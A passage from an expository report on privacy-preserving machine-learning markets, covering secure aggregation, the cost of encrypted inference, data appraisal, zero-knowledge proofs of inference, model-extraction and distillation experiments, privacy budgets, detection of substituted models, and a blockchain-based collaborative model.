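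Secure aggregation hides the individual changes. Suppose Hospitals A, B and C want to change one weight by 0.3, 0.5 and −0.2. Each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number: 4.1 for A and B, 2.6 for A and C, and 1.7 for B and C. In each pair, one hospital adds the number to its change and the other subtracts it from its own.

| Hospital | True change | Random numbers | What the server sees |
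|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | +4.1 +2.6 | 7.0 |
| B | 0.5 | −4.1 +1.7 | −1.9 |
| C | −0.2 | −2.6 −1.7 | −4.5 |
| Total | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |

The server learns only the total, 0.6. The hospitals have to trust it not to team up with two of them to work out the third's number. They also have to trust each other with the model, because in the usual design every hospital receives a copy in every round and could keep it.

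Secure aggregation works well for training but is hard to combine with the payment rules. To pay Hospital B for lowering the loss, the operator has to know how the model performs with and without B's contribution, which secure aggregation hides. The hospitals could calculate those losses under secure computation, which takes more processing, or agree to fixed shares of the revenue.

Federated learning takes little computation compared with the other cryptographic methods because each hospital trains on unencrypted data. A model with a million weights takes up about 4 megabytes, and each hospital would send and receive that much per round. Secure aggregation adds little to this if no hospital drops out halfway. But federated learning covers only training. When the clinic wants a prediction, it still has to show the patient's details to whoever runs the model, unless it uses one of the other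 methods or receives a copy of the model.

### What a hidden prediction costs

How long secure computation takes depends mainly on the size of the model, and it is already practical for a small model like the hospitals'. *Federated Inference* (2026) found that, for small neural networks on ordinary processors, a prediction shared between two parties took about 0.07 to 0.13 seconds, and one shared between five took several seconds. These times leave out network delays, so a clinic would wait longer, but even a minute would be acceptable before sending a patient home.

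Language models are much harder to run under encryption. *EncFormer* (2026) combines homomorphic encryption with secure computation to run BERT-base, a small language model from 2018. Without encryption, BERT-base takes about 4.5 milliseconds to process a text on a single graphics processor. The encrypted version takes more than two minutes, roughly 30,000 times as long, and is slightly less accurate, mostly because of the approximations.

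The larger models in the table have 7 to 13 billion weights, and the times are for generating one token.

| Method | Model | Time | Data exchanged | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inference | BERT-base | 0.0045 s per text | none | *EncFormer* |
| Secure computation, two parties | Small neural networks | 0.07–0.13 s | network not included | *Federated Inference* |
| Secure computation with a dealer (SIGMA) | 7–13 billion weights | 23–38 s per token | 12–19 GB, plus 255–419 GB prepared in advance | Das and colleagues |
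| Secure computation, three parties (PUMA) | 7–13 billion weights | 164 s per token | 2.1 GB | Das and colleagues |
| Homomorphic encryption and secure computation (BumbleBee) | 7–13 billion weights | 832 s per token | 5.6 GB | Das and colleagues |
| Homomorphic encryption (NEXUS) | 7–13 billion weights | about 28 min per token, or 52 s in batches of 32 | one exchange | Das and colleagues |

At BumbleBee's speed, a 300-token summary of a patient's notes would take almost three days. SIGMA's much shorter time leaves out the preparation, in which the dealer has to send at least 255 GB of random material for each query. Sending that much would take more than five hours over a 100-megabit-per-second connection.

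The rows are a good guide to the order of magnitude, but they don't show which system is best. Das and colleagues checked all 1,891 pairs among their 62 systems and found only one pair whose published results they could compare directly. The systems in every other pair differed in what they protected, which parties had to be trusted, which overheads were counted or how much the model had been altered. Every reported speed-up also involved some change other than better cryptography.

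Progress on model size has also stalled. The largest standard language model in the audit to run fully under cryptography has 13 billion weights, and that was achieved in 2024. Of two larger models, one is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 2.8 billion of its 16.4 billion weights for each token, and the other, with 70 billion weights, was only partly encrypted. Das and colleagues estimate that fully protecting a model with 70 billion weights would raise the time per token from tens of milliseconds to between about two minutes and several hours. Smaller improvements continue, and *FuseFSS* (2026) reduced SIGMA's computing time, communication and preparation by 16% to 26% on a larger version of BERT.

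Trusted hardware belongs to a different range altogether:

- *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) ran Llama 2 models with up to 70 billion weights on protected central processors and lost less than 10% of throughput, the amount of text processed per second. On Nvidia's H100 graphics processor the loss was 4–8%.
- *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found larger losses on the same type of chip, of 17.7% for one model and 21.1% for another.
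- Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a loss of only 1–3% on the newer B200 chip with carefully configured software, and 30–40% with standard software. They work for Confidential.ai, which sells such systems.

Even the worst of these losses is tiny compared with a 30,000-fold slowdown. Anyone who wants to sell a large language model's answers on private data therefore has little choice today but to trust a chip manufacturer. The three hospitals can avoid this because a useful readmission model can be small.

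### Appraising data before paying

Secure computation also offers a partial solution to Arrow's paradox, in which a buyer can judge information only by acquiring it. The buyer and seller can compute a score for how much the data would improve the buyer's model, and reveal only that score, without either seeing the other's inputs.

Xu develops this idea from an earlier paper, *Data Appraisal Without Data Sharing* (Xu, van der Maaten and Hannun, 2020), in which the buyer already has a model, some training data and a test set. The obvious way to appraise the seller's data is to retrain the model with it and measure the drop in loss on the test set. However, training under secure computation is slow, and nobody can watch it to see whether it is going well.

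They estimate the drop in loss instead. A gradient shows how a small change in each weight would change the loss. Let g_test be the average gradient on the buyer's test set, g_new the average gradient on the seller's records, and H a table describing how the gradients on the buyer's training data change as the weights move. Then

predicted drop in loss ∝ g_test · H⁻¹ · g_new.

The score is high if training on the seller's records would move the weights in a direction that improves predictions for the test patients. Suppose a model has a single weight, with g_test = 0.4 and H = 2. A record with a gradient of 0.5 scores 0.4 × 0.5 / 2 = 0.1, and one with a gradient of −0.5 scores −0.1, because training on it would make the model worse.

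The buyer can calculate g_test · H⁻¹ alone, without encryption, and reuse it for every seller. Only g_new and one final multiplication need secure computation, which takes about as much computation as a single pass of training over the seller's data.

Xu and colleagues tested the score on deliberately damaged datasets. When they swapped some of the labels on images of handwritten digits, the score's ranking had a correlation of 0.96 with the damage done. Retraining could match or beat this, but with badly chosen settings it reached only 0.72 despite using 16 times the computing time. On breast-cancer records, the average correlation with the true benefit was 0.88 for clean data and 0.81 when a third of the measurements were missing, though results with missing data varied widely between runs.

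The score can also fail. In one test the buyer had mostly pictures of planes and needed more pictures of cars. Among datasets in which more than half the pictures were already of cars, the correlation fell to 0.25. The buyer could learn from the score that it needed more pictures of cars, but not how many would be too many. The method also assumes a simple kind of model, such as logistic regression, whose loss has a single lowest point.

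#### Choosing a partner among real hospitals

A hospital may want to appraise another hospital's data before choosing a model. *Privacy-Preserving Dataset Combination* (2025) and a chapter of Xu's dissertation describe a method for this called SecureKL. The two hospitals use secure computation to train a small model to identify which of them a record came from. If the model does this poorly, their patients are similar, and SecureKL predicts that combining the data will help.

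Xu tested SecureKL on intensive-care records from 12 American hospitals, each of which wanted to predict which patients would die. Xu measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. Ten of the 12 hospitals could have made their model worse by choosing the wrong partner. With SecureKL, adding one partner improved the model at 10 hospitals, and adding two or three improved it at all 12.

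These results are weaker than they sound. In Xu's figures, a hospital adding one partner would have done as well by picking at random as by using SecureKL. About three-quarters of the 132 possible pairs helped, and the average gain in AUC across all pairs was about 0.014, compared with 0.011 for the partner SecureKL chose. With two partners, SecureKL's average gain was 0.027, compared with 0.024 for a method that required each candidate to hand over 10% of its records. On a second dataset, about incomes in American states, SecureKL was no better than the alternatives.

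Similarity between patients predicts little about whether their data will help. SecureKL's score, which is higher the less alike the patients are, had a correlation of about −0.18 with the actual gain, which accounts for only 3% of the variation between partnerships. Encryption did not cause this weak correlation, since the encrypted scores ranked partners almost exactly as the unencrypted ones did. A market would do better to use a buyer's own model and test set whenever they exist.

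#### Sellers and buyers who cheat

Both of these methods assume honest-but-curious participants, but a seller has an incentive to submit good records for the appraisal and deliver bad ones after the sale. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Private Utility Signaling for Data Markets*, propose a check based on a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the data change. Wang and colleagues replace it with a check that takes about 2 milliseconds for a 32-megabyte dataset, compared with 119 seconds for the secure version of the older method.

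Their system, SecDVA, also protects the whole appraisal against a buyer or seller who breaks the rules. The operator supplies random numbers in advance and must not collude with either side. In their test on a small image model, the main part of the appraisal took 8,572 seconds (nearly two and a half hours) and exchanged 6,674 GB of data over a simulated network running at 10 gigabits per second. At 1 gigabit per second, sending the data alone would take about 15 hours.

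Wong, Ciampi and Torkamani (2025) report that *PrivaDE* takes less than 15 minutes for models with millions of weights, by testing only a small representative part of the data. That would be a reasonable wait before a purchase worth thousands of dollars. Because nobody else sees the test set, a buyer could still use a misleading one to make good data look poor and then bargain for a lower price.

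The score also reveals something about the data, and a buyer who asks for many appraisals could use the scores to reconstruct records. To limit this, Xu and colleagues suggest revealing only whether the score passes a threshold that the buyer sets beforehand.

In *Should We Combine Our Data?*, Haghifam, Patel and colleagues (2026) study how two hospitals can check whether their labels conflict when the whole exchange must satisfy differential privacy. The hospitals want to know whether one model of an agreed kind could fit both sets of records without mistakes, or whether every such model would get at least t records wrong. They want t to be as small as possible, so that they can detect small conflicts. A trusted third party could run the check with t of about 1/ε, where ε is the privacy parameter, whatever the kind of model. Without a third party, t needs to be only slightly larger if the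 model is a single cut-off on one measurement. If the model weighs d measurements together, t can grow at least in proportion to d, and collecting more records does not remove the problem.

These limits apply to protocols that do not rely on cryptography. Hospitals that accept cryptography's assumptions could in principle use secure computation in place of the trusted third party, adding the noise before anyone sees the result. Haghifam and colleagues' theorem therefore shows what hospitals lose by protecting privacy without cryptography, and so what they could gain by using it.

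### Proving which model gave the answer

The clinic pays for answers from the hospitals' best model, but the operator could save money by running a cheaper one. A zero-knowledge proof can rule this out without showing the clinic the model. The operator first publishes a commitment, a short string of data that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. With each answer, it sends a proof that the committed model produces that answer from the patient's details. An operator that used different weights would have only a negligible chance of producing a valid proof.

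Checking a proof can take far less work than repeating the calculation. Suppose someone claims that multiplying two tables of numbers, M and N, gives a third table, P, and each table has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Repeating the multiplication takes a billion steps. Checking whether M × (N × r) equals P × r, where r is a column of numbers the checker picks at random, takes only three million steps, and a wrong P would almost certainly fail. Proof systems combine random checks of this kind with encryption that hides the model's weights.

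The proofs take a long time to make. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) tested an existing system, zkLLM, on the language model Llama-2-7B. The proof took 388 seconds to make and 2.4 seconds to check, and was 183 kilobytes long. *DiFR* (2025) reports that another system took about 2,646 seconds per token on the same model, and that using zkLLM to prove a 2,000-token answer from a slightly larger model would take about 18 days.

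Results for smaller models vary just as much. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) took 104 seconds to prove the calculation of the smallest version of the 2019 language model GPT-2 on a 16-token text, and 526 seconds for a larger version. *NanoZK* (2026) projects about 14 minutes for the smallest version. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a paper on proving how a model was trained, the proving time for a 512-token text rose from 16 seconds at 125 million weights to 131 seconds at 13 billion. The systems ran on different hardware and did not all prove the same parts of the calculation.

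A readmission model is far smaller than any of these. NanoZK took about 6.3 seconds on one ordinary processor to prove a single component of a small language model, so the hospitals might be able to prove each prediction within seconds. Proving each one would be worthwhile if a wrong prediction could send a patient home too early.

For larger models, the operator can prove a randomly chosen part of the calculation instead of all of it. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes that the operator commit to every intermediate number and reveal those on one randomly chosen path through the network. Checking the path takes 12 milliseconds, but the check detects cheating only if the altered numbers lie on that path, and the operator also has to reveal the weights along it. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) instead has the operator prove the calculations in randomly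 chosen layers, and reports one trial on a model with 70 billion weights.

A zero-knowledge proof hides the model from the clinic, but the operator still sees the patient's details because it needs them to calculate the answer. The proof also doesn't guarantee that the model is good, since the hospitals could commit to a bad model and correctly prove that every bad prediction came from it.

### Private inputs can still be false

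None of these methods can verify that a hospital's records are true. *Privacy-Preserving Dataset Combination* acknowledges that its protocol keeps the computation private even if a participant enters false data, but that the protocol does not detect the false data. A check like Wang and colleagues' can establish that a seller delivered the same records it submitted for appraisal, but a seller would pass if it submitted the same fabricated records both times. Secrecy also makes fraud easier, because nobody can inspect the records for signs of fabrication, such as every patient having the same birthday.

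Bluemke and colleagues describe how a trusted source can digitally sign data so that others can later verify where it came from, even if they see only the one fact they need. A laboratory could sign each blood test, and hospitals could then prove under encryption that their training records contain only signed results. This moves the trust from the hospitals to the laboratory. Signatures would help less with a doctor's diagnosis, because the hospital itself records it.

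The remaining defence is to pay for results on a test set that the contributors cannot influence. The hospitals can use secure computation for this scoring too.

Encryption also leaves some information exposed. Das and colleagues note that an observer may learn how long the input was, how many tokens the model produced and how much data the parties exchanged. Most systems hide the model's weights but not its design. The clinic also receives every answer in full, so it can save the answers and learn from them, however well the records and weights are hidden.

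## Experiments on what paid answers give away

A clinic that saves the hospitals' answers can use them to rebuild the model, which researchers call model extraction. The answers may also reveal something about the patients in the training data. The hospitals, in turn, could charge the clinic for their best model and answer with a cheaper one. Researchers have studied all three problems in the laboratory, mostly on models they trained or ran themselves.

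### Copying a model from 21 answers

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed how few answers a copy can take. Suppose the hospitals use logistic regression with 20 details about each patient. The model multiplies each detail x by a weight w, adds a constant β, and turns the total into a risk p:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + … + w₂₀x₂₀ + β)).

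This rearranges to

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + … + w₂₀x₂₀ + β.

The clinic knows the patient's details and has paid for p, so each exact answer gives it one linear equation. The model has 21 unknowns (20 weights and β), so 21 suitable answers determine it completely.

Two answers are enough to work out a model that uses a single detail, the number of earlier admissions. If the risk is 0.20 for a patient with no earlier admissions, β is ln(0.20/0.80), or −1.39. If the risk is 0.50 for a patient with one, the weight plus β is ln(0.50/0.50), or 0, so the weight is 1.39. The clinic can then calculate for itself that a patient with two earlier admissions has a risk of 0.80.

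This limits what the hospitals can earn, because selling predictions from a simple model one at a time is close to selling the model itself for the price of 21 queries. At $5 per prediction, a clinic that wants 500 predictions should pay $2,500. If it copies the model instead, it pays $105 for 21 answers and can then score every patient it ever treats. To collect $2,500 from 21 answers, the hospitals would have to charge about $119 per answer, which few clinics would pay for one patient.

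The clinic can copy the model by asking ordinary questions about its first 21 real patients, provided that no patient's equation can be derived from the others. It would need more patients if some detail, such as use of a rare drug, hardly ever varied. Copying takes the same number of answers whether the model was built from a thousand records or ten million.

### What less precise answers protect

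Tramèr and colleagues tested copying on public datasets, with models that returned either exact probabilities or only a label such as yes or no. The figures below are averages over several datasets.

| Model | Answers returned | Queries | Agreement with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Probabilities | 41 | 100% |
| Logistic regression | Labels only | 827 | over 99% |
| Small neural network | Probabilities | 5,410 | over 99.9% |
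| Small neural network | Labels only | 108,200 | about 99% |

Copying a logistic regression model took about twenty times as many queries when the service returned only labels. At the same ratio, copying the hospitals' model would take about 420 queries and cost $2,100, which saves little for a clinic that wants 500 predictions. The clinic would also have to ask about carefully chosen imaginary patients, and the hospitals might notice.

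How much an honest buyer loses by receiving only labels depends on how it uses the answers. A clinic that sends a nurse to every patient with a risk above 20% loses nothing if the hospitals tell it only which patients those are, but a clinic that wants to rank its patients loses most of what it was paying for. Rounding the probabilities takes less information away from buyers, but it also protects the model less. Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding to four or five decimal places had no effect on copying. Rounding to two or three places made the copies less accurate, but they were still much better than copies made from labels.

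A differentially private model can still be copied. For example, a model that ignores its training data and gives every patient a risk of 0.5 is perfectly private and easy to copy. If the hospitals trained their model with differential privacy, a copy made from its answers has the same privacy guarantee, so theft costs the hospitals money but does not expose patients any further.

The researchers also copied models through the paid services of Amazon and BigML. Amazon charged $0.0001 per prediction, and copying each of four models cost between 3 and 15 cents. The researchers attacked only models in their own accounts, so the experiments show that the services revealed enough to make copying possible, but not how many customers would do it. A hospital can sue a clinic that breaks a contract, and a copy goes out of date as treatments change, so the hospitals could still charge for a model that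 they kept improving.

### Copying a language model

A buyer can use a large language model's answers to train a smaller model, called the student, to imitate the larger one, called the teacher. This is called distillation. Nobody can work out the teacher's billions of weights from its answers, but the student can be useful without being an exact copy. Stanford's Alpaca project trained a small model on 52,000 examples generated by OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and AI companies have since reported distillation campaigns against their own models. Sellers often forbid distillation in their terms, but a question asked to collect training data looks like any other question.

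*DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) compared nine settings of the defences a seller could apply to its answers. The student model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, learned from the answers of a larger teacher, Qwen3-14B, to 10,000 prompts. The table gives scores on competition mathematics for the strongest setting of each defence. The last column gives the score an honest buyer would get from the defended teacher.

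| Defence | Student's score | Honest buyer's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 78.4% |
| Heavy paraphrasing | 69.4% | about 72% |
| Deliberate errors in 30% of answers | 66.6% | about 60% |
| Answers cut off at 512 tokens | 64.4% | about 68% |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4% | 12.6% |

Most of the defences harmed the honest buyer more than they harmed the copier. Paraphrasing lowered the honest buyer's score on programming problems by about 12%. Only removing the reasoning clearly hurt the copier's student model, and it did nothing to stop the student learning to program.

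The 12.6% is puzzling, because removing the working from a finished solution should not change whether its final answer is right. The removal may have damaged many of the answers, in which case the student did badly partly because it was learning from broken solutions. Jiang reports that this student ended up substantially worse than the same model before it had seen any of the teacher's answers, but gives no score for that starting model. The starting model was already capable, so it is hard to tell how much of the 67.8% without a defence came from the teacher, and therefore how much there was for the defences to prevent.

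Later work suggests that a seller can hide the reasoning and keep the answer. In the method of Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-then-Edit*, the teacher first solves the problem normally. A small model reduces the solution to an outline, a program merges some of the steps, and the teacher writes the result up in dense prose that leaves out the intermediate details. The original final answer goes at the end, unchanged. The researchers compared this with two earlier defences, one that disturbs the teacher's choice of words as it writes (ADS) and one that retrains the teacher's last layer (DOGe). These are the results on school mathematics problems for one of the four students, Qwen2.5-1.5B:

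| Defence | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.7% | 74.2% |
| ADS | 71.7% | 38.9% |
| DOGe | 91.8% | 72.8% |
| Edited reasoning | 90.7% | 11.2% |

Editing roughly doubled the processing per answer. An AI judge rated the edited text at most 6.2% less natural than the original, compared with 27% to 47% less natural for ADS. The larger drawback for honest buyers, which accuracy scores do not measure, is that a doctor who wants to check the reasoning behind an answer can no longer follow it step by step.

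Both papers' main results come from copiers who train on whatever they receive. A more careful copier could discard the edited reasoning and keep the correct final answers. Jiang points out that a copier could also have the student model write its own reasoning and check it against the bought answers. The models were also far smaller than the ones companies sell. The experiments therefore show more reliably that a defence fails than that it works, because a defence that cannot stop the simplest copier will not stop a better one.

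None of this helps the three hospitals if they sell only a risk score. A score contains no reasoning to hide, and the clinic could use the scores it pays for to copy the hospitals' model.

### Recovering the training data

Some models store their training records. Tramèr and colleagues trained one such model, a kernel logistic regression, on images of handwritten digits and then copied it. The copy contained recognisable versions of the training images. A model with 21 weights fitted to thousands of patients can hold much less detail about any one patient.

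A language model trained on doctors' notes is a greater worry because it may repeat passages word for word. Membership tests, which try to tell whether a record was in the training data, may not warn a seller of this. Liu, Evans and Xiong (2026) prove in *Beyond Indistinguishability* that a model can do well on membership tests and badly on measures of word-for-word repetition, or the reverse.

Membership tests depend on how much training raised the probability of a passage, whereas extraction depends on how high the probability ended up. Suppose training on an unusual note raises the chance that the model will produce it from one in a trillion to one in a billion. The thousandfold rise may reveal that the note was in the training data, but a buyer would need about a billion attempts to obtain the text. By contrast, a standard consent form was easy to predict before training, so its probability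 hardly changes, but the model will readily reproduce it.

Differential privacy limits how much a model can increase the chance of recovering a passage, but not how high that chance ends up. Under a bound that Liu and colleagues use, with ε = 1 and δ = 0, a passage that someone could guess half the time without the model can be recovered at most 73% of the time with it. For a passage with a one-in-a-billion chance, the limit is about 2.7 in a billion. Recovery therefore remains likely mainly for text that is already predictable, which should concern publishers more than patients. The guarantee covers single records, so if twenty notes mention the same diagnosis, the hospitals have to count all twenty as one record to protect it fully.

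Liu and colleagues propose measuring extraction by the number of queries an attacker should expect to need. A model meets their standard at level b if every protected passage of a given length takes at least 2^b queries on average. To estimate b, they look at how highly the model ranks each correct next token. If a passage has three tokens that the model ranks first, second and fourth, an attacker with full control of the settings could produce it with probability at most 1 × ½ × ¼ = ⅛, so b is 3. The estimate is deliberately pessimistic because it assumes the attacker has all the text before the passage and settings chosen with knowledge of the right answer.

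They applied the measure to Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available model, with passages from a collection of books and b set at 32, or about 4.3 billion queries:

| Version of the model | Passages extractable within the limit |
|---|---|
| Original | 20% |
| Trained to follow instructions and to avoid repeating its sources | 0.4% |
| The same, with limits on the token probabilities shown to users | 0.03% |

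At a tenth of a cent per query, 4.3 billion queries would cost $4.3 million, so many of the passages counted as extractable would not be worth extracting. But a buyer who would accept any protected passage has better odds than one who wants a particular passage. If a million passages each need 4.3 billion attempts, the chance that a single answer contains one of them could be as high as 1 in 4,300.

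Differential privacy had a smaller effect, reducing extraction in tests on GPT-2 trained further on company emails. Lowering ε reduced extraction further only to a limited extent, especially for passages of ten tokens. All these measurements required access to the model's internal rankings, so the researchers used open models and not commercial services. A seller could run the same test on its own model before offering it for sale, but a buyer or a patient could not.

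### The privacy budget as a limit on sales

If the hospitals answer questions directly from their records, the epsilons add up across all buyers, since two clinics could compare what they bought. This limits how much the hospitals can sell. Suppose the hospitals promise that no patient will ever lose more than ε = 1 in total, and they sell counts such as the number of patients readmitted last year. With the standard noise, the typical error in a count (its standard deviation) is √2/ε. If they plan to sell k answers and divide the budget equally, each has an error of √2 × k:

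| Answers sold in total | ε for each | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.4 patients |
| 10 | 0.1 | 14 patients |
| 100 | 0.01 | 141 patients |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 1,414 patients |

If the true count is 415, an error of 14 is tolerable, but an error of 1,414 makes the answer useless. Sharper accounting reduces the error when there are many answers. Under a theorem in Dwork and Roth's textbook, with δ at one in a million, the typical error for 1,000 answers falls to about 240, which is still too large.

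Each sale therefore uses up part of the privacy budget. An answer sold to one clinic for $10 may use up ε that another clinic would have paid $50 for, so the hospitals should charge at least what the same ε could earn elsewhere. Unlike most digital goods, these answers are not free to supply again. New patients bring new budgets, but the budget for last year's patients never refills.

Predictions from a model trained with differential privacy do not use any of the privacy budget, but each retraining on the same patients does. Monthly updates at ε = 0.5 would use 6 in a year, by simple addition, for a patient whose record was in every update. The hospitals therefore have to limit updates rather than predictions, but frequent updates would also make an old copy of the model less valuable.

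### Getting a cheaper model than the one paid for

A seller saves money if it answers with a smaller model than the one it advertises, or with a compressed version that stores each weight less precisely. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, examined how well a buyer could detect this from the outside. Compression turned out to be the hard case:

- **Writing style.** Earlier researchers had trained classifiers that told different models apart with about 98% accuracy, and larger from smaller models of the same series with about 80%. Between a model and its compressed version, accuracy was about 50%, no better than guessing.
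- **Asking the model what it is.** Models usually named their family correctly but not their size or whether they were compressed. A hidden instruction from the seller could also make them give another name.
- **Standard exams.** A Llama model with 70 billion weights scored 78.2% on a general knowledge exam and its compressed version 77.8%. A version with 8 billion weights scored 62.8%, so an exam could catch that substitution unless the seller recognised the questions and sent them to the real model.
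- **Comparing many answers statistically.** This detected compression in some larger models. When only 20% of the answers came from the compressed version, the test did no better than chance.
- **Token probabilities.** These gave the strongest evidence, but the buyer needs a trusted copy of the model to compare with, and several sellers did not reveal the probabilities at all. Even the same model gave slightly different values on different hardware and software.

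A seller that substitutes the compressed model for only a few answers can easily escape detection, but it saves little money. If it uses the compressed model for one answer in five, it gets only a fifth of the possible savings.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer test that is cheap enough to run routinely. It is designed for checking resellers, which offer many companies' models through one service. The buyer repeatedly asks the model to choose from a short list, such as a set of numbers or colours. Models pick some options more often than others. If the genuine model picks 7 about 60% of the time, the buyer should see 7 about 30 times in 50 answers. Seeing it only 10 times would be very strong evidence of a different model. The full test asks five such questions 50 times each and combines the results into one probability that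 a difference so large would arise by chance.

The researchers tried every pairing of 16 current models, including several from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the test usually detected the substitution. For the four models they studied in most detail, it was right more than 99.5% of the time and cost $0.003 to $0.048 per audit. The buyer also has to collect the genuine model's answers once for comparison, which cost at most $0.96.

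This is clearly better for catching a complete switch to another product. However, the 16 models were not compressed versions of one another, so the results do not overturn the earlier finding about compression. A reseller could also evade the test by recognising the five questions and sending them to the genuine model. A reseller serving the right model could fail because it had changed a setting. The standard threshold allows a 5% chance of a false alarm, so a buyer who audited an honest reseller every week should expect two or three false alarms a year. Miao and colleagues cite separate measurements that found deceptive claims among unofficial resellers, but their own experiments do not show how common such deception is.

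The clinic could not use this test on the hospitals, because nobody else sells their model and there is no trusted version to compare it with. The hospitals would also save almost nothing by replacing their logistic regression, which runs in a fraction of a second. They might be more tempted to skip an expensive update and keep selling last year's model.

Precise answers help a buyer detect cheating by the seller, but they also make the model easier to copy. Cai and colleagues note that several large providers removed or restricted a feature of their language models after researchers showed that it could be used to reconstruct detailed probabilities. Buyers thereby lost a way to check what they were getting. If the hospitals gave exact risk scores, the clinic could solve for the model's 21 weights and check whether the 22nd answer fits, but it would then have a copy of the model. A zero-knowledge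 proof could avoid this conflict by letting the hospitals prove that a rounded score or a plain yes or no came from the right model without revealing the exact probability.

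## A prototype with open data and a free public model

Copying threatens the hospitals' income only because they charge for answers and keep the model private. In *Decentralized & Collaborative AI on Blockchain*, Harris and Waggoner (2019) objected that the large datasets behind AI are generally proprietary, that companies often sell predictions per query, and that published models go out of date unless somebody keeps collecting data. In the system they built at Microsoft Research, the data and the model are public, anyone may use the model for free, and money changes hands only when people contribute data.

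### How the shared model works

The model is stored in a smart contract on Ethereum, a public blockchain that thousands of computers copy and check. Anyone who adds a training example pays a fee, because those computers must repeat the calculation and store the result. Using the model is free, because a user can read it from any copy of the blockchain and run it on their own machine.

A new example passes through three parts of the program. The first checks it and takes any deposit, the second stores it on the blockchain, and the third trains the model on it. Whoever sets up the contract can choose which version of each part to use.

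A clinic that runs a public model itself needs no proof of which model produced the answer, and the model cannot be stolen because it is already public. The clinic also does not depend on one company staying in business. Harris (2020), in *Analysis of Models for Decentralized and Collaborative AI on Blockchain*, gives the example of someone deciding whether to buy a fitness tracker from a start-up that may go bankrupt. If the tracker's model is on a blockchain, it will remain available after the start-up closes. However, this design gives up input privacy, because every contributed example becomes public.

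The model earns no fees, so contributors need another reason to take part. Harris and Waggoner suggest three schemes. The simplest awards points and badges and otherwise relies on goodwill, as Wikipedia does, while the other two use money.

### A bounty for lowering the loss

In the bounty scheme, a sponsor such as a university or a company pays for improvements to the model:

1. The sponsor deposits the bounty and divides a test set into 100 equal parts. It publishes a hash of each part, so it cannot change any of them later without being caught.
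2. The contract picks 10 of the hashes at random, and the sponsor has to publish the matching parts.
3. Each contributor deposits a stake of one unit of currency and adds data. The model trains on each contribution in turn.
4. At the end, the sponsor publishes the other 90 parts. The contract checks them against the hashes and works out the payments.

Each payment equals the model's loss before a contribution minus its loss after, a rule from Abernethy and Frongillo. For a bounty of 100 units, this rule would require every contributor to stake 100 units, which Harris and Waggoner considered infeasible. Their contract instead applies the rule 100 times, with a stake of one unit each time. Each round skips the contribution of anyone whose balance has fallen below one unit.

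Suppose a unit is $1,000, so the bounty is $100,000. As in the earlier example, Hospital A moves the loss from 0.50 to 0.35, Hospital B moves it to 0.40, and Hospital C moves it to 0.20.

| Contributor | Original rule | Bounty scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | +$15,000 | +$15,000 |
| Hospital B | −$5,000 | −$50 |
| Hospital C | +$20,000 | +$15,050 |
| Total | $30,000 | $30,000 |

Hospital B drops out after one round, having lost $50. From then on, the contract compares C's model with A's, so C earns $150 a round instead of $200.

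The small stake makes it easy to join, but it also means that a careless contributor can lose no more than $1,000, however much damage they do. A guess that lowers the loss by 0.01 earns $1,000 over the 100 rounds, while one that raises it by 0.01 costs $10. Guessing could therefore be profitable even if it helped only one time in fifty. An honest contributor, however, can lose money by repairing somebody else's damage. If Hospital C had lowered the loss only from 0.40 to 0.38, it would have gained $20 in the first round. In the second, the contract would have compared its 0.38 with A's 0.35, and C would have dropped out with a net loss of $10. Harris and Waggoner write that they believe the incentives are strongly aligned, and leave further analysis to future work.

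In total, the contract pays out the bounty multiplied by the fall in loss, provided the last contributor does not drop out. In the example, the other $70,000 stays locked in the contract permanently, which blockchain developers call burning it. If the sponsor could recover that money, it would gain by choosing a test set with wrong answers. Every honest contribution would then appear worthless, and the sponsor would keep both the bounty and the better model. Harris and Waggoner also considered giving the remainder to charity but thought this was open to manipulation, presumably because a sponsor could name an account it secretly controlled.

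Burning the remainder makes this an expensive way to buy data. The sponsor must expect to lose the whole bounty, but in the example the hospitals receive only 30 cents of each dollar.

Publishing 10 parts early protects contributors from another fraud. A sponsor could put false answers in the test set, submit matching data under another name, and win back much of its bounty along with the honest contributors' stakes. The chance that all 10 published parts were genuine would be about 1 in 1,700 if half of the 100 parts were false, but about 1 in 3 if only 10 were. The check also works only if contributors recognise false answers, which is easier with pictures of handwritten digits than with patients' readmissions.

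### Deposits, refunds and other people's mistakes

The second paid scheme, called deposit, refund and take, uses the current model instead of a test set to judge new data, so the model has to be fairly accurate from the start. The scheme also doesn't need a sponsor.

Suppose someone submits a film review labelled "positive" with a $10 deposit. After a waiting period, the contract checks how the current model classifies the review. If the model also rates it positive, the contributor gets the $10 back and earns a point. If not, people who already have points can report the review and share the deposit in proportion to their points. Someone with 30 of the 100 points awarded so far would get $3. Contributors cannot report their own data, and using a second account to do so gains them little until that account has earned points too. After a longer wait, the contract's creator can collect any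 unclaimed money, and later anybody can.

The waiting period gives others time to correct a false label by submitting the same review with the right one. Harris and Waggoner suggest at least a week. The wait needs to be longer if the model takes many examples to learn something new. If the model changes quickly, a burst of false data could sway it for long enough for the attacker to collect refunds, so the required deposit is higher when the last update was recent.

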